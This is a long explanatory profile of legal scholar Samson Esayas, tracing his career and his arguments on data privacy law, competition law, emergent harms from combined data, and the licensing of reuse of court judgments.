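# Samson Esayas: a legal scholar's career from Oslo to BI Norwegian Business School and back

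## From law studies in Ethiopia to a doctorate in Oslo

Samson Yoseph Esayas is a legal scholar who works on data protection law, competition law and the regulation of artificial intelligence. He is a professor at the Norwegian Research Center for Computers and Law (NRCCL) in Oslo. He also holds a 20% position at BI Norwegian Business School, according to his profile at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center.

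Data protection law (Esayas usually writes "data privacy law") governs what organisations may do with information about people. In the EU its main text is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which Norway also applies. An organisation needs a legal basis and a specific purpose for each use of personal data, and the people concerned have rights against it, such as seeing what it holds on them. Competition law, which Americans call antitrust, forbids rivals to form cartels and dominant firms to abuse their position, and it lets authorities block harmful mergers. Its traditional concern is whether a firm's conduct raises prices or reduces quality, choice or innovation (as the University of Oslo explains in its outline of Esayas's doctoral project), rather than privacy as such.

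The NRCCL is part of the University of Oslo's Faculty of Law. One of its founders was Jon Bing, a professor of legal informatics, the study of law and computing together. He died in January 2014, and Weitzenboeck, Mahler and Jones (2015) introduced a journal issue in his memory. Some of what Esayas wrote at the NRCCL in his first years looks odd for a lawyer because it includes diagrams and software tests, but it fits that tradition.

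He took his law degree at Hawassa University in southern Ethiopia in 2008 and then lectured at Mekelle University, in the north, until 2010. He joined the NRCCL as a researcher in 2011 and finished a Master of Laws at Oslo in 2012. (The dates are those in BI Norwegian Business School's *Samson Yoseph Esayas*, his staff profile.)

### Cloud computing and legal risk

In 2012 he wrote a commentary on Ethiopia's ban on Skype, which he called "an excessive stretch", and gave a talk on what the dwindling supply of old-format internet addresses meant for developing countries. He gave another talk that year on cloud computing and the EU's rules on sending personal data abroad, a subject he continued to work on.

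Cloud computing means renting storage and processing power on somebody else's machines. Customers may have little idea which country those machines are in, yet under EU law the legality of a data transfer depends on where the data go. The contracts are also long and hard to read. In 2016 Esayas and two NRCCL colleagues, Kevin McGillivray and Tobias Mahler, published "Is a Picture Worth a Thousand Terms?", a paper on whether it would help to show cloud users the contract terms and data protection requirements visually.

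Much of the rest of his early work came out of RASEN, a three-year research project that the European Commission funded and that ended in 2015. According to his biographies, Esayas worked on several EU and Norwegian government projects, which they don't name; RASEN is the one he thanks in his papers from these years. RASEN set out to address two problems, according to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects. Large networked systems are too complex to assess all at once, and the people who assess risks on paper and those who test the software seldom use each other's results. The partners included the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, Germany's Fraunhofer FOKUS and the company Software AG. The NRCCL's lawyers were responsible for developing a way to manage legal risk that would fit with a security assessment, according to the University of Oslo.

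In *Utilizing Security Risk Analysis and Security Testing in the Legal Domain*, a paper for a 2013 workshop, Esayas (2014) argued for assessing security and legal risks together. Regulators were imposing large fines after security breaches at the time. He proposed that a company take its list of security risks, identify the legal consequences of each, and then rank the risks again with those consequences in mind. He also wanted companies to use security tests to check whether they were obeying the law. Esayas, Mahler and Solhaug (2015) made a shorter argument for the combined approach in *An Integrated Approach for Compliance and Security Risk Assessment*. They wrote that organisations protect their systems partly out of self-interest and partly because the law requires it, so technical and legal risks often need to be considered together.

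The second ranking can differ from the first, for reasons given in the paper's footnotes. An engineer might judge a data breach by the number of records lost, but under the UK law Esayas cited, the more important question was whether the breach was likely to cause damage or distress. A tribunal overturned one fine, over files that had ended up in a rubbish bin, because the case did not meet that test. Liability is also not automatic when something goes wrong, because an exception may apply, a third party may be responsible, or the victims may never sue.

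### "Modelling compliance risk", step by step

The fullest statement of this work is "Modelling compliance risk: a structured approach", which Esayas and Mahler published in 2015 in the issue of *Artificial Intelligence and Law* honouring Bing. They started from the problem that a company trading in many countries falls under more rules than it can monitor with equal care. It makes sense to focus on the greatest risks, but that requires a list of risks, and companies usually drew theirs up through unstructured brainstorming. Esayas and Mahler had attended a three-hour meeting that identified only one compliance risk.

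They proposed a five-step process instead. RASEN's version adapts ISO 31000, an international standard for managing risk, and its order of work appears in the project's final evaluation, *Use case evaluation v.2*, by Molnar, Eilertsen and colleagues (2015).

The team first establishes the context, meaning the system under study, the business around it and the laws that might apply. It then identifies the compliance issues. Esayas and Mahler have the team write each legal requirement into a template, so that rules from quite different statutes take the same form. The team then looks for risks by asking how the company might break each requirement. It estimates how likely and how bad each risk is, and finally evaluates the risks, deciding which ones the company can accept and which need action.

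Esayas and Mahler used diagrams for the third of these tasks, which had previously been done by brainstorming. They drew them in the style of CORAS, a graphical language for risk analysis with symbols for threats, vulnerabilities, threat scenarios, unwanted incidents and assets. In an ordinary security analysis, the asset might be a customer database. In *Structuring Compliance Risk Identification Using the CORAS Approach: Compliance as an Asset*, Esayas (2014) had already suggested treating compliance with the law as the asset to protect and a breach of the law as the damage.

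In his workshop paper, Esayas cited a 2013 EU regulation that required certain breaches of personal data to be reported within 24 hours of detection. A team diagramming this rule would put compliance with the deadline at one end, as the asset, and a late report next to it, as the unwanted incident. The team would then work backwards to possible causes. For example, an alert might arrive on a Saturday and go unread until Monday (the threat scenario) because the company never decided who is on duty (the vulnerability). The lawyer knows about the deadline and the engineer knows about the unread alerts, and a shared diagram helps them understand each other. Since legal requirements tend to follow recurring patterns of wording, software can also draw part of the diagram from the template.

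Esayas, Mahler and three co-authors applied the integrated method to a decision about adopting cloud services and presented the case at a conference in Florence in September 2015. They found that the method made the search for risks more structured, produced reusable results and left less to individual judgement. RASEN also tried its compliance method on two live systems. One was an online bank built by EVRY. The other was Medipedia, the Romanian firm Info World's health portal, where patients store their medical histories and which had more than 125,000 visitors a week. According to Molnar and colleagues, Info World had previously checked its legal compliance with a checklist.

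These results are encouraging, but they come from people with a stake in the method. The firms that tried it were partners in the project and graded the results against their own wish lists. This is decent evidence that a company can use the method, but it doesn't show whether the method finds more risks than an experienced lawyer with a good checklist would, which is harder to test.

### The doctoral project

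For his doctorate, which the University of Oslo funded, Esayas moved from studying companies' legal risks to studying companies whose business was personal data. The project's core question, according to the University of Oslo's *Data Privacy and Competition Law in the Age of Big Data*, was what the commercialisation of personal data means for the foundations and boundaries of EU data privacy law and competition law.

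Under that heading he asked three narrower questions. The first was how the trade in data had changed what firms do with it, and whether the EU's privacy rules were still adequate. The second, on competition law, was whether a firm could use its control over data to shut out rivals, and whether it could exercise market power by giving its users worse privacy, much as a monopolist raises prices. The third was where the two bodies of law support each other and where they conflict.

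The questions are connected because so many digital services are free. According to Esayas's project description, Google offered more than 100 services, over 70 of them free, and users gave up their data in return. He acknowledged that such services were valuable, citing an estimate from *The Economist* that free services such as search and online maps were worth 280 billion US dollars a year to Europeans and Americans. But he worried about a "race to the bottom", in which a company that breaks privacy rules beats its law-abiding rivals because it gets more data. A breach of privacy law would then distort the market that competition law is meant to protect, and a lawyer would need to know both fields to see the whole problem.

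Lee Bygrave and Inger Ørstavik, both of Oslo's Department of Private Law, supervised him. Bygrave is a professor at the NRCCL who has worked on technology regulation for three decades and has advised the European Commission and the Norwegian government, according to the University of Oxford's *Lee Bygrave*. Rolf Weber of the University of Zurich was the outside commentator at the department's midway assessment of the project.

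The University of Oslo lists the articles Esayas published from 2016 to 2019 under SIGNAL, an NRCCL project whose other papers are mostly about internet security, encryption and the GDPR. His own articles moved steadily away from those subjects. A long article from 2017 on the idea of "emergent properties" is still about data privacy law, but a shorter one from the same year discusses Facebook's purchase of WhatsApp. In 2018 he wrote about market power where the price is zero, and in 2019 he examined how the European Commission had handled privacy in its merger decisions.

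### Brisbane and Washington

Esayas was in Brisbane in early 2018, and two articles on Australian law followed that year. With Angela Daly, he compared a proposed Australian right for consumers to access and use their data with its European counterparts. With Dan Svantesson, he wrote about what Australia could learn from Europe's recent dealings with digital platforms. The first article's subject fits his doctoral questions well, because a right to access one's own data gives people some control over it and can also make it easier for them to switch to a competitor.

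While he was there, Eva Dobos interviewed him about an upcoming trip to Washington. The Future of Privacy Forum, an American non-profit organisation that each year selects privacy research it considers useful to policymakers, had invited him. In a message that the University of Oslo published, Esayas explained that he would discuss his paper at the Forum's event at the Senate. Dobos described this as a trip to "give a presentation to the U.S. Senate", but he was not testifying at a Senate hearing.

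In his 2017 article on emergent properties, Esayas argued that data combined from many services can carry privacy risks that none of the separate collections has. The article received an honourable mention in the Future of Privacy Forum's *Privacy Papers for Policymakers 2017* (2018), a digest of ten papers, of which six received the award itself, one received the student award and three received honourable mentions. His later biographies list this as the "Privacy Papers for Policymakers Award". Reviewers scored the submissions for originality, quality of writing and usefulness for policy. The article used Google and Facebook as its main examples of the problem, and that year's reviewers included an employee of each company.

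### The defence

Esayas had planned to submit his thesis in autumn 2019, the same year he took up a post at BI. He defended it on 20 April 2020, on Zoom because the pandemic had closed the university, in a session open to the public. The University of Oslo had arranged to post a recording of his trial lecture, the public talk that a Norwegian doctoral candidate gives before the defence, on the preceding Friday. Vice Dean Tarjei Bekkedal chaired the defence, and the audience could ask questions.

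Eirik Østerud, a professor at Oslo, led the examining committee. The first opponent was Björn Lundqvist of Stockholm University, and the second was Orla Lynskey of the London School of Economics. Lundqvist had co-edited *Competition Law for the Digital Economy*, a 2019 book that includes a chapter by Esayas on privacy as a form of quality that firms compete on.

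## What the thesis and book argue about personal data and market power

Esayas's thesis applies one idea to data protection law and competition law. A company's actions can each be lawful but cause harm in combination, so the law should address their combined effect as well as each action. According to the University of Oslo's summary, both fields must account for the possibility that fully compliant actions together break the rules, or at least go against their spirit.

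He took the idea from systems theory, which engineers use to understand systems with many interacting parts. A property is "emergent" if the whole has it and no part has it alone. A traffic jam, for example, is a property of many cars together, and every driver in it may be obeying the law. *The Important Role of Emergence in Conceptualizing the Challenges of New Technologies*, a law journal article, identifies the fallacy of composition as the mistake this way of thinking guards against. The fallacy is to wrongly attribute the properties of the parts to the whole. A regulator commits it by checking a company's services one by one, finding each lawful and concluding that the company's conduct as a whole is fine.

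In *Delimitis*, a 1991 case about a pub tenant's contract with a brewery, the EU's Court of Justice held that courts must consider the combined effect of all the similar contracts in a market, even if one contract alone would not shut anyone out. Esayas wants lawyers to reason this way much more often, including about one company's conduct across many services.

### Why combined data is a different problem

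He worked the argument out for data protection first, in the 2017 article that earned him the trip to Washington. According to its summary in the Future of Privacy Forum's digest, the EU's practice of judging each use of data separately is "atomized" and rests on two assumptions. One is that a company can tell its uses of data apart and say which data belongs to which use. The other is that people's rights are safe as long as every use complies.

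The thesis describes the breakdown of the first assumption as an institutional problem, and it is mostly a matter of scale. A bookshop that keeps addresses for deliveries can easily say what the addresses are for. Google was combining data from its many services, and almost any use of a service generates more data. If someone looks up a restaurant on a phone, the record might help improve the map, rank search results and choose adverts. It is then hard to say which purpose the record belongs to, and hard for a regulator to check whether the company has kept to it.

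Even if the company kept perfect records, combining data from many services could expose a person in a way that no single collection does. Esayas calls this overexposure and links it to the loss of "practical obscurity", the protection people have when facts about them are available but so scattered that anyone is unlikely to put them together. The phrase comes from a 1989 US Supreme Court decision about the FBI's compilations of criminal records. The Court held that releasing a compiled file would invade someone's privacy even though many of the entries were already public in courthouses around the country.

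An invented example shows how this could happen online. A woman uses one company's map, calendar and video services. Her map history shows that she visits the same office building every second Tuesday, but the building houses a dentist, an accountant and a cancer clinic. Her calendar has "Dr L., 10 am" on those days, which could be the dentist. She has also watched videos about choosing a wig, which could be for a costume party. Each record reveals little about her health, but together they strongly suggest that she is having chemotherapy, which she may not have told her employer. The company collected these records for the ordinary purposes of giving directions, sending reminders and recommending videos.

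Esayas went further when he explained the article to Dobos, saying that such knowledge gives companies power over people, who become predictable and easy to nudge towards whatever is profitable. This part of the argument is weaker, because a company can know a lot about someone without being able to steer them.

Under the GDPR, combining data is itself a use of data that needs its own purpose and legal basis, and companies must carry out an impact assessment before any high-risk use. These rules make the gap narrower than the word "atomized" suggests. But a company can still go through these checks one at a time, so it may miss that a new dataset that looks harmless when combined with one existing dataset could be harmful when combined with fifty.

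His remedy is to place "enhanced responsibility" on certain companies, based on everything they do with personal data and how widely they combine it. A company like Google would therefore have more responsibility than the bookshop, even if both handled each piece of data correctly. It is difficult to decide which companies this should cover.

### Competing on privacy

Competition lawyers often test market power by asking whether a firm could raise its price without losing too many customers. This test doesn't help much when the price is zero. Esayas took up the problem in slides for a November 2017 talk, and the University of Oslo published the slides.

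Against sceptics who doubted that data gave a firm much market power, Esayas pointed to a feedback loop in data businesses, where more users produce more data, which improves the service and attracts more users. The variety of the data and the speed of collecting it matter as well as the volume. The sceptics argued that consumer data is everywhere, that one firm's use of it doesn't stop another firm from using it, and that users can easily switch to a competitor.

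He also pointed to cases outside the technology industry. In 2014 the French competition authority ordered the energy company GDF Suez to open part of its customer database to rivals, partly because the company had not acquired the data by competing for it. The Belgian National Lottery was fined €1.19 million for using data from its legal monopoly to enter an open market. Esayas asked whether the same reasoning could apply if Google used people's Gmail contacts to launch a social network. That case is harder because no law had given Google a monopoly on email.

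The slides distinguish between privacy as a fundamental right and privacy as a non-price parameter, something other than price on which firms compete. Esayas developed the second approach. It suits competition law better because an authority only has to decide whether a merger or agreement would give firms less reason to offer privacy, not how much privacy people deserve.

That still requires a theory of harm, an explanation of how the damage would occur, and Esayas thought earlier writers had neglected this. In *Privacy as a Non-Price Competition Parameter*, he examined three such theories for mergers. The first is based on quality. If privacy is part of a product's quality, a merger may allow the new firm to collect more data for the same free service, much as a manufacturer without rivals might use cheaper parts. The second is based on consumer choice. People who care about privacy may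 lose the one service that suited them, even if most users notice no change. The third involves the loss of a "maverick", an unusually aggressive competitor that keeps the rest of the market in check. Authorities have long worried about mergers that remove a firm known for low prices, and a firm known for strong privacy could play the same role.

The European Commission accepted that firms could compete on privacy but cleared Facebook's 2014 purchase of WhatsApp. It reasoned that WhatsApp was unlikely to start collecting more data for advertising, because some users would switch to less intrusive apps. In his slides, Esayas objected that the Commission overestimated users' power to hold a company to account over its privacy policy and was wrong to treat weaker privacy as unprofitable. Later events supported his objection. WhatsApp announced in 2016 that it would share users' phone numbers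 with Facebook, and in 2017 the Commission fined Facebook €110 million for misleading it during the review about whether Facebook and WhatsApp accounts could be matched.

In his slides, Esayas acknowledges several unsolved questions: when two firms count as competitors on privacy, what counts as a reduction in privacy, what evidence would prove it, and what level of privacy a competitive market would produce. A price rise from €10 to €11 is easy to see, but it is much less clear whether a company has reduced privacy if it collects more location data and deletes it sooner.

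### Adblock Plus and the two kinds of abuse

The other practices the thesis summary covers are cartels and refusals to deal. Its main example of both is Adblock Plus, a free program that hides adverts on web pages. The program's owner, the German company Eyeo, lets some adverts through if they are unobtrusive enough, and charges larger advertisers for this "whitelisting".

The thesis summary says that Google, one of the customers, paid Eyeo millions to restrict its ad blocking and invest less in the market, and that the German and Austrian competition authorities found the agreement anticompetitive. Esayas takes the agreement as evidence that firms can form a cartel over privacy just as they can over prices.

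The German authority, the Bundeskartellamt, gives a more limited account in *Proceeding against whitelisting contract between Google and Eyeo terminated after amendments* (2019). It says the two authorities closed the case once the companies had changed their contract. The Bundeskartellamt called the agreement anticompetitive, but its statement announces no fine or formal decision that the companies had broken the law. It objected less to the whitelisting than to extra clauses that limited Eyeo's freedom to develop its products, expand and invest.

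The statement also discusses ad blocking and never mentions privacy. Blocking an advert can also block the tracking that comes with it, but ad blocking and privacy aren't the same thing. Princeton CITP's *AdNauseam, Google, and the Myth of the “Acceptable Ad”* points out that Eyeo's "Acceptable Ads" scheme dealt with how adverts look and how users experience them, rather than with surveillance. So the case is good evidence that a large advertising company can pay to restrain a product that protects users, but weaker evidence of a "privacy cartel".

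Refusals to deal raise a different difficulty, because EU law seldom forces a dominant company to do business with others. Under the Court of Justice's 1998 *Bronner* judgment, which concerned a newspaper that wanted to use a rival's home-delivery network, the claimant generally has to show that access is indispensable. If Google removes Adblock Plus from its app store, Google Play, it can reply that people can still get the program from the Chrome browser's store or the developer's website. If it then blocks the Chrome version, it can point to the website. Esayas argues that an authority should consider all these moves together, because a company that controls several routes to the customer could close them one by one without any single refusal meeting the test.

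The argument is a good one, but the thesis summary simplifies the history behind it. The summary says that in 2012 Google removed the program's extension from Chrome and its website from Google's search results. A press release from Adblock Plus (2013) describes something narrower. In December 2012 Google moved the extension to another category in the Chrome Web Store and stopped showing it in the store's own search results. When the developers listed the program again as an "app", Google took it down within 12 hours. Google removed the program from Google Play later, and VentureBeat (2013) printed Google's email about the removal, dated 13 March 2013.

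HEXUS reported that the Chrome store's search had begun to cover only apps, leaving out extensions, so even this change may not have been an attack on Adblock Plus. Other developers were already complaining about it in November 2012, in a forum thread called *Chrome Web Store default search type is Apps?*

Users could also still install the program from the website, as its developer, Palant (2013), told them in *Adblock Plus for Android removed from Google Play store*. When a reader suggested suing, he answered that Google was free to set the rules in its own store. But he also explained that installing the program outside the store required allowing software from "untrusted sources", which users normally shouldn't do. Few people may have been willing to install it that way.

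Google's removal of Disconnect Mobile the following year fits the privacy argument better. According to the EFF, an American digital rights group, blocking adverts was only incidental to the app's primary goal. Esayas's slides list Disconnect's 2015 complaint as a possible case of abuse.

### What the book adds

Oxford University Press published the book in 2024 as *Data Privacy and Competition Law in the Age of Big Data*. Esayas said that finishing it had been a long and sometimes "incredibly frustrating" journey. According to the Nordic Centre for Internet and Society's *Published book by Samson Esayas*, the book opens with an introductory part, and the second part applies the idea of emergent properties to data privacy law and competition law in turn. The third and longest part deals with how the two fields interact.

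The book's framework is broader than the one in the 2017 article. The competition chapter in the second part covers "digital ecosystems", the families of connected products that companies such as Google and Apple sell or give away, and harms that emerge from them. Like the thesis, the third part covers mergers and agreements to limit privacy. It also has a chapter on excessive data collection and unfair privacy policies as abuses of a dominant position. Its final chapter argues for moving beyond "either/or" approaches, which assign a problem to one body of law or the other.

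Some competition scholars doubt that the emphasis on ecosystems adds much. *Do Ecosystems Exist in EU Competition Law?* questions whether the term rests on a distinct legal theory or is just an evocative name for the expansion of digital conglomerates. Esayas answers this doubt with the Adblock Plus example, in which the combination of app store, browser and search engine changes the legal analysis, but it is unclear whether many real cases resemble it.

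### The case for keeping privacy out

Critics' more basic objection is that competition authorities are the wrong people to protect privacy. The American Antitrust Institute (2021) called antitrust an imperfect tool for the job "at best". Authorities mainly measure harm through prices, and many of the products in question are free. Competition remedies can also make privacy worse, since a common one is to make a dominant technology company share its users' data with rivals. The French order against GDF Suez, which Esayas cites as a useful precedent, required this kind of sharing.

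It is also hard to judge whether a merger that leads to more data collection makes a service worse. Some people will gladly give up data for better recommendations, so the service might get worse for one user and better for another, and a competition authority has no obvious way to weigh these effects against each other. Europe already has data protection authorities with their own law and expertise, and a second set of regulators might contradict them. Even MacCarthy, who accepts in *Can Antitrust Enforcement Improve Privacy Protection?* that authorities could in principle block a merger to preserve competition on privacy, distinguishes this from the realistic prospects of doing it.

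Esayas replies in his 2017 slides that data protection law and competition law do different jobs. Data protection law sets a minimum that every company must meet, while competition law should make it possible for companies to win customers by offering more. He adds that a competition authority can use data protection law as a guide to what counts as harm instead of inventing its own standard, and that the two kinds of regulator should work together closely.

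This reply answers the worry about duplication well. If two messaging companies both obey the GDPR and one has much better privacy, a data protection authority has no reason to stop the other from buying it, but a competition authority might. The reply is weaker on how to measure privacy, because the GDPR offers little help in valuing privacy above the legal minimum, where Esayas wants companies to compete.

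### How later law compares

The courts took up part of this question in a case Esayas had followed from the beginning. In February 2019 the Bundeskartellamt prohibited Facebook from combining user data from different sources, as Cleary Gottlieb's *German Competition Law Newsletter* (2019) reported. The authority argued that a dominant company abuses its position if it imposes data terms that violate data protection law. It relied on German cases about unfair contract terms, one of which Esayas had named in his 2017 slides as a possible benchmark.

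A court in Düsseldorf suspended the ban that summer. According to a later issue of the Cleary Gottlieb newsletter, the judges accepted that some violations of data protection law might be an abuse of dominance but disagreed with the authority's reading of those cases. In June 2020, two months after Esayas's defence, Germany's Federal Court of Justice sided with the authority in interim proceedings, as PYMNTS's *Germany's Antitrust Regulator Releases Its 2019 Annual Report* (2020) noted.

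In July 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held in *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* that a competition authority may find a breach of the GDPR if it needs to do so to establish an abuse of dominance. The authority must cooperate with the data protection regulators and may not contradict their decisions. The Court also said that access to personal data had become a significant parameter of competition, and that ignoring data protection rules would mean ignoring this economic reality. The ruling is close to Esayas's view of how data protection and competition law should fit together, including the need for cooperation.

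The judgment gives less support to his central claim. The Court considered each of Facebook's possible legal justifications separately and doubted that most could work without users' consent. The conduct in the case probably broke the GDPR, whereas Esayas is most concerned with conduct that complies at every step. The Court also ruled that the GDPR's stricter rules for sensitive data can cover website visits that reveal something about a person's health, whether or not the company was looking for that information. Existing law may therefore protect the woman with the wig videos better than the 2017 article implied.

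The Digital Markets Act, which the EU adopted in 2022, comes closer to his remedy. It applies to "gatekeepers", very large companies whose platforms connect businesses with consumers. Article 5(2) forbids them to combine personal data from a core service, such as a social network, with data from their other services or from third parties unless the user has had a real choice and consented. The rule treats the combination as the source of the risk and places a heavier duty on a few companies than on others. In April 2025 the Commission fined Meta €200 million under this provision because it made users either accept the combination of their data for personalised adverts or pay for a subscription.

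But companies qualify as gatekeepers under the Act mainly because of their revenue or market value and the number of users on each platform. Van den Boom finds that the Commission assesses a company's power across its whole ecosystem only in a very limited way, whereas Esayas would have it examine that power. The Act also lets users agree to have their data combined. If Esayas is right that people can do little to discipline companies over privacy, many will click "accept" and be as exposed as before.

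The Court of Justice has since removed part of the obstacle in refusal-to-deal cases, but in a different way. Google had declined to make an electric-car charging app from the energy company Enel work with Android Auto, its system for using phone apps on a car's display. In February 2025 the Court held that such a refusal can be an abuse even if the platform is not indispensable, provided that the dominant company built the platform for others to use as well and that access would make the app more attractive to consumers. Google Play is a platform for other companies' apps, so a developer in the position of Adblock Plus could argue that removal from the store was an abuse without showing that Google had blocked every other way to reach users.

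The developer might still lose. The Android Auto case was about making an app compatible, not removing one from a store, and the Court allowed a company to refuse access if it would endanger the platform's security or integrity. Google said in 2013 that it removed Adblock Plus for interfering with other services without authorisation. A court would have to decide whether protecting adverts counts as protecting the platform.

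## The move to BI, the Harvard visit and the return to Oslo

In 2019, while finishing his thesis, Esayas became an associate professor at BI Norwegian Business School, a private institution in Oslo. He joined the Department of Law and Governance and taught data protection law, competition law and AI regulation. According to BI, he has also taught at the University of Oslo and Queen Mary University of London.

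Esayas won the King's Gold Medal for the thesis in September 2021. According to BI Norwegian Business School's *BI researcher awarded His Majesty the King´s Gold Medal* (2021), the medal has gone to young researchers every year since 1995, for outstanding dissertations assessed at the University of Oslo. Esayas was one of seven recipients that year. The award comes with the chance of an audience with the King, which he said he and his family were "really looking forward to".

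The next month BI made him its researcher of the month and interviewed him. He said that technology companies know so much about people that they have more power over them than any other companies in history, and that they use their wealth to buy up or cripple competitors. He mainly wanted to influence policy, but he thought businesses could also use his research by treating privacy as a competitive advantage. "Maybe it's far-fetched," he said, but he wanted companies to compete as hard to protect people's data as they do to collect it. He named his mother, Kiros Baraki, who raised three children alone, as his role model.

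He was right to add the caveat, because a company that makes its money from targeted advertising earns more by collecting data, and its users can't easily check what it does. Competition on privacy therefore needs some outside help. Esayas said the hardest part of his work was finding a way for the public to oversee technology companies without hindering innovation.

In October 2022, he presented the argument to the section for IT and data protection policy at Norway's Ministry of Local Government and Regional Development, according to BI Norwegian Business School's *Talk at the Ministry of Local Government and Regional Development*. He said the law lacked rules for the privacy risks that emerge when companies combine data.

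In a 2023 article, he also extended the idea of emergence to private law, which governs disputes between individuals or companies. He added the fallacy of division, the mistake of blaming a part for something that belongs to the whole. Suppose a delivery robot injures a pedestrian because its maker's software, a supplier's sensor and the city's map data interacted in a way nobody foresaw. Holding the sensor company responsible could be an example of this mistake. According to the abstract on his profile at BI Norwegian Business School, Esayas thinks the wish to avoid it can explain why some people propose giving AI systems legal personality. He wants the law to be open to the possibility of harm without a perpetrator. But the pedestrian would still need compensation, which a robot with legal personality but no money couldn't pay.

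### The 3AI project

Esayas did much of his AI work at BI as part of the Triple Partnership for Responsible AI (3AI), a three-year project funded by the Research Council of Norway. The partners were BI's Nordic Centre for Internet and Society, Harvard's Berkman Klein Center and the Institute for Technology and Society in Rio de Janeiro (ITS Rio). They were concerned that organisations were adopting AI without enough thought for who would benefit or be harmed.

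The project had two questions, according to the Research Council of Norway. One was how researchers, students and community organisers around the world could work together to understand AI's effects on different groups and countries. The other was how academic knowledge could help decision-makers in companies and government make sure AI does some social good. Both are about how to collaborate, so it makes sense that the project mostly produced meetings and teaching.

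The partners held four international conferences, in Oslo, Rio and Cambridge, Massachusetts, which drew more than 250 participants. They also hosted four panels at outside conferences and organised more than ten other events. BI developed an executive course on responsible AI leadership, which attracted about 50 students from Norwegian companies and public bodies. (The Research Council dates the course to both autumn 2022 and September 2023. The earlier run may have been the pilot.) These numbers are respectable for a project of this kind, but they measure attendance. The second question was about whether ministries and companies did anything differently afterwards, and the numbers are no evidence of that.

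At the five-day summit in Rio, Esayas spoke on the opening panel about European AI policy, including problems of privacy and discrimination. The EU's AI Act was still a proposal then. Two days later he moderated a panel on regulatory sandboxes, schemes in which an organisation develops a system under a regulator's guidance. The speakers included officials from the Norwegian and Brazilian data protection authorities, according to BI Norwegian Business School's *Global Summit on Responsible AI in Rio*.

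It is less clear who ran the project. Esayas led it at BI, according to his profile at the Berkman Klein Center, but BI Norwegian Business School's *3AI* doesn't name a leader. It lists him as one of three researchers, with Christian Fieseler, a professor in the Department of Communication and Culture, and Santiago Uribe.

### Harvard, and back to the NRCCL

In 2023 Esayas was a visiting researcher at the Berkman Klein Center, where he worked on a project about AI's effects on society and how different parts of the world govern it. He also wrote an essay on the AI Act that year. According to his CV at BI Norwegian Business School, he stayed on as a faculty associate until 2024.

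His return to the University of Oslo is harder to date, because neither university appears to have announced it. BI Norwegian Business School still listed him as an associate professor in April 2025. By February 2026, a profile on the Berkman Klein Center's website listed him as an associate professor at the NRCCL with a 20% position at BI, so he probably moved between those dates. By October 2026, another profile on the Center's website listed him as a professor. That suggests a promotion in 2026, but it could have come earlier, since such profiles often go out of date. In August 2026, his BI page listed him as an adjunct professor at the top and as an associate professor in the biography below.

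He now leads the Research Network on Regulatory Developments in Cybersecurity, according to the Berkman Klein Center. He also worked on security in his first years at the NRCCL, looking for ways companies could assess security and legal risks together.

### Who may reuse court judgments

A better documented collaboration, with the Oslo law professor Malcolm Langford and others, is about how people use court judgments published online. Publication lets people check whether courts treat similar cases alike, and it gives companies material for legal research tools. It also lets landlords check whether applicants have been in rent disputes. One way for a state to keep the benefits and limit the harm is to publish the judgments under a licence that sets out how people may use them.

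The Council of Europe, the international organisation behind the European Convention on Human Rights, commissioned a study of such licences. In *Licensing of Reuse of Judgments*, Baste, Esayas and Langford (2024) compared England and Wales, France, Estonia, Finland and Norway. They studied the rules and held seven interviews with officials. For each country they asked whether there was a licence, whether users needed approval, what the terms were and whether there were technical limits, such as a cap on downloads.

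Neither the Convention nor the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights obliges states to put judgments online, as long as the public can access them in some other way. If a state allows reuse, the EU's Open Data Directive permits only licence conditions that are objective, proportionate, non-discriminatory and justified by a public interest. The GDPR also generally applies to personal data in the judgments.

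The five countries use that room very differently. Finland removes identifying details before publication and then lets people use the text in any way the general law allows. France removes the parties' names and uses one open licence for everyone, including businesses, but makes it a crime to use judges' identities to analyse or predict their decisions, punishable by up to five years in prison and a fine of €300,000. French officials told Baste and his co-authors that the ban was aimed mainly at commercial products that compare judges and lawyers. As written, though, it also seems to cover a sociologist studying whether some judges reject more asylum claims than others.

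England and Wales usually leave names in judgments and regulate how the judgments are used instead. Anyone may copy, publish or sell them under a general licence, but anyone who wants to analyse them by computer must apply to the National Archives. Applicants must explain, among other things, how they will check for bias and prevent people from being re-identified. The Archives were receiving about five applications a month and rarely rejected one, though they often asked applicants to change their plans.

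This scheme is close to the reasoning in Esayas's thesis. A single judgment in an online archive may do its subject little harm, but a searchable collection of all of them could destroy the practical obscurity that once protected people, so a stricter rule for the collection is sensible. However, the licence doesn't define "computational analysis", which weakens the scheme. Baste and colleagues note that, on a strict reading, the term would cover using a language model to summarise a judgment. Many law students probably do this already.

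Estonia generally publishes the names of people convicted of crimes. The main safeguard on its public website is a CAPTCHA, a test to distinguish humans from machines, which is meant to prevent bulk downloading of judgments. Software can get access through a separate channel with approval from the Ministry of Justice, but the ministry doesn't advertise this channel or publish its conditions. Six organisations had access in 2024, including a bank and a loan management company. Lenders are among the users one would worry about most, although the conditions forbid them to store personal data from the judgments separately.

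Norway is the exception. Its Supreme Court publishes all its decisions for anyone to reuse, but the Court Administration gives most lower-court judgments to only three private legal publishers, under a 2008 agreement. The publishers remove identifying details from the judgments they select and must delete the rest immediately. Lovdata, one of the three, published about 3% of all judgments in 2020. Readers need a subscription for some of what the publishers put online.

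Baste and colleagues question whether this arrangement complies with the Open Data Directive, which restricts exclusive deals and calls for the conditions for reuse to be available online. Norway's conditions are not public. They also require a publisher to hold a permit from the data protection authority under a system that predates the GDPR, and it is hard to see how a new company could get one. The arrangement also raises a competition problem because the Norwegian publishers, like the Belgian lottery in Esayas's 2017 slides, didn't get their data by competing for it. But there is a serious privacy argument for limiting access to a small group, since the judgments they receive still contain all the names.

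None of the five countries had a dedicated system for checking whether people obeyed the terms. Officials in Estonia knew of no violations, but they had no way to look for them. The National Archives in London relied on tip-offs and had sent one formal cease-and-desist letter. A licence can also do little once the data have spread. Another European government, which the study doesn't name, published a large number of judgments with the names left in, and financial companies soon began downloading them. The government took them all down, but the copies stayed in circulation.

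That case is a reason not to rely much on licences. If nobody monitors compliance or can recall the data, protection has to come mostly from what a court removes before publication and from technical limits on bulk access. Baste and colleagues partly recognise this, and recommend that countries consider legal, organisational and technical measures together. They also propose that a European working group draw up two to four model licences, from very open to quite restrictive, because countries want different things from publication. States could then adapt these models. They seem worth having, if only because French users who want to connect their software to the judicial courts' database must accept three overlapping sets of terms. But the study's interviews were all with officials, and the companies that download judgments might have given a less reassuring account of how much the terms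 matter to them.

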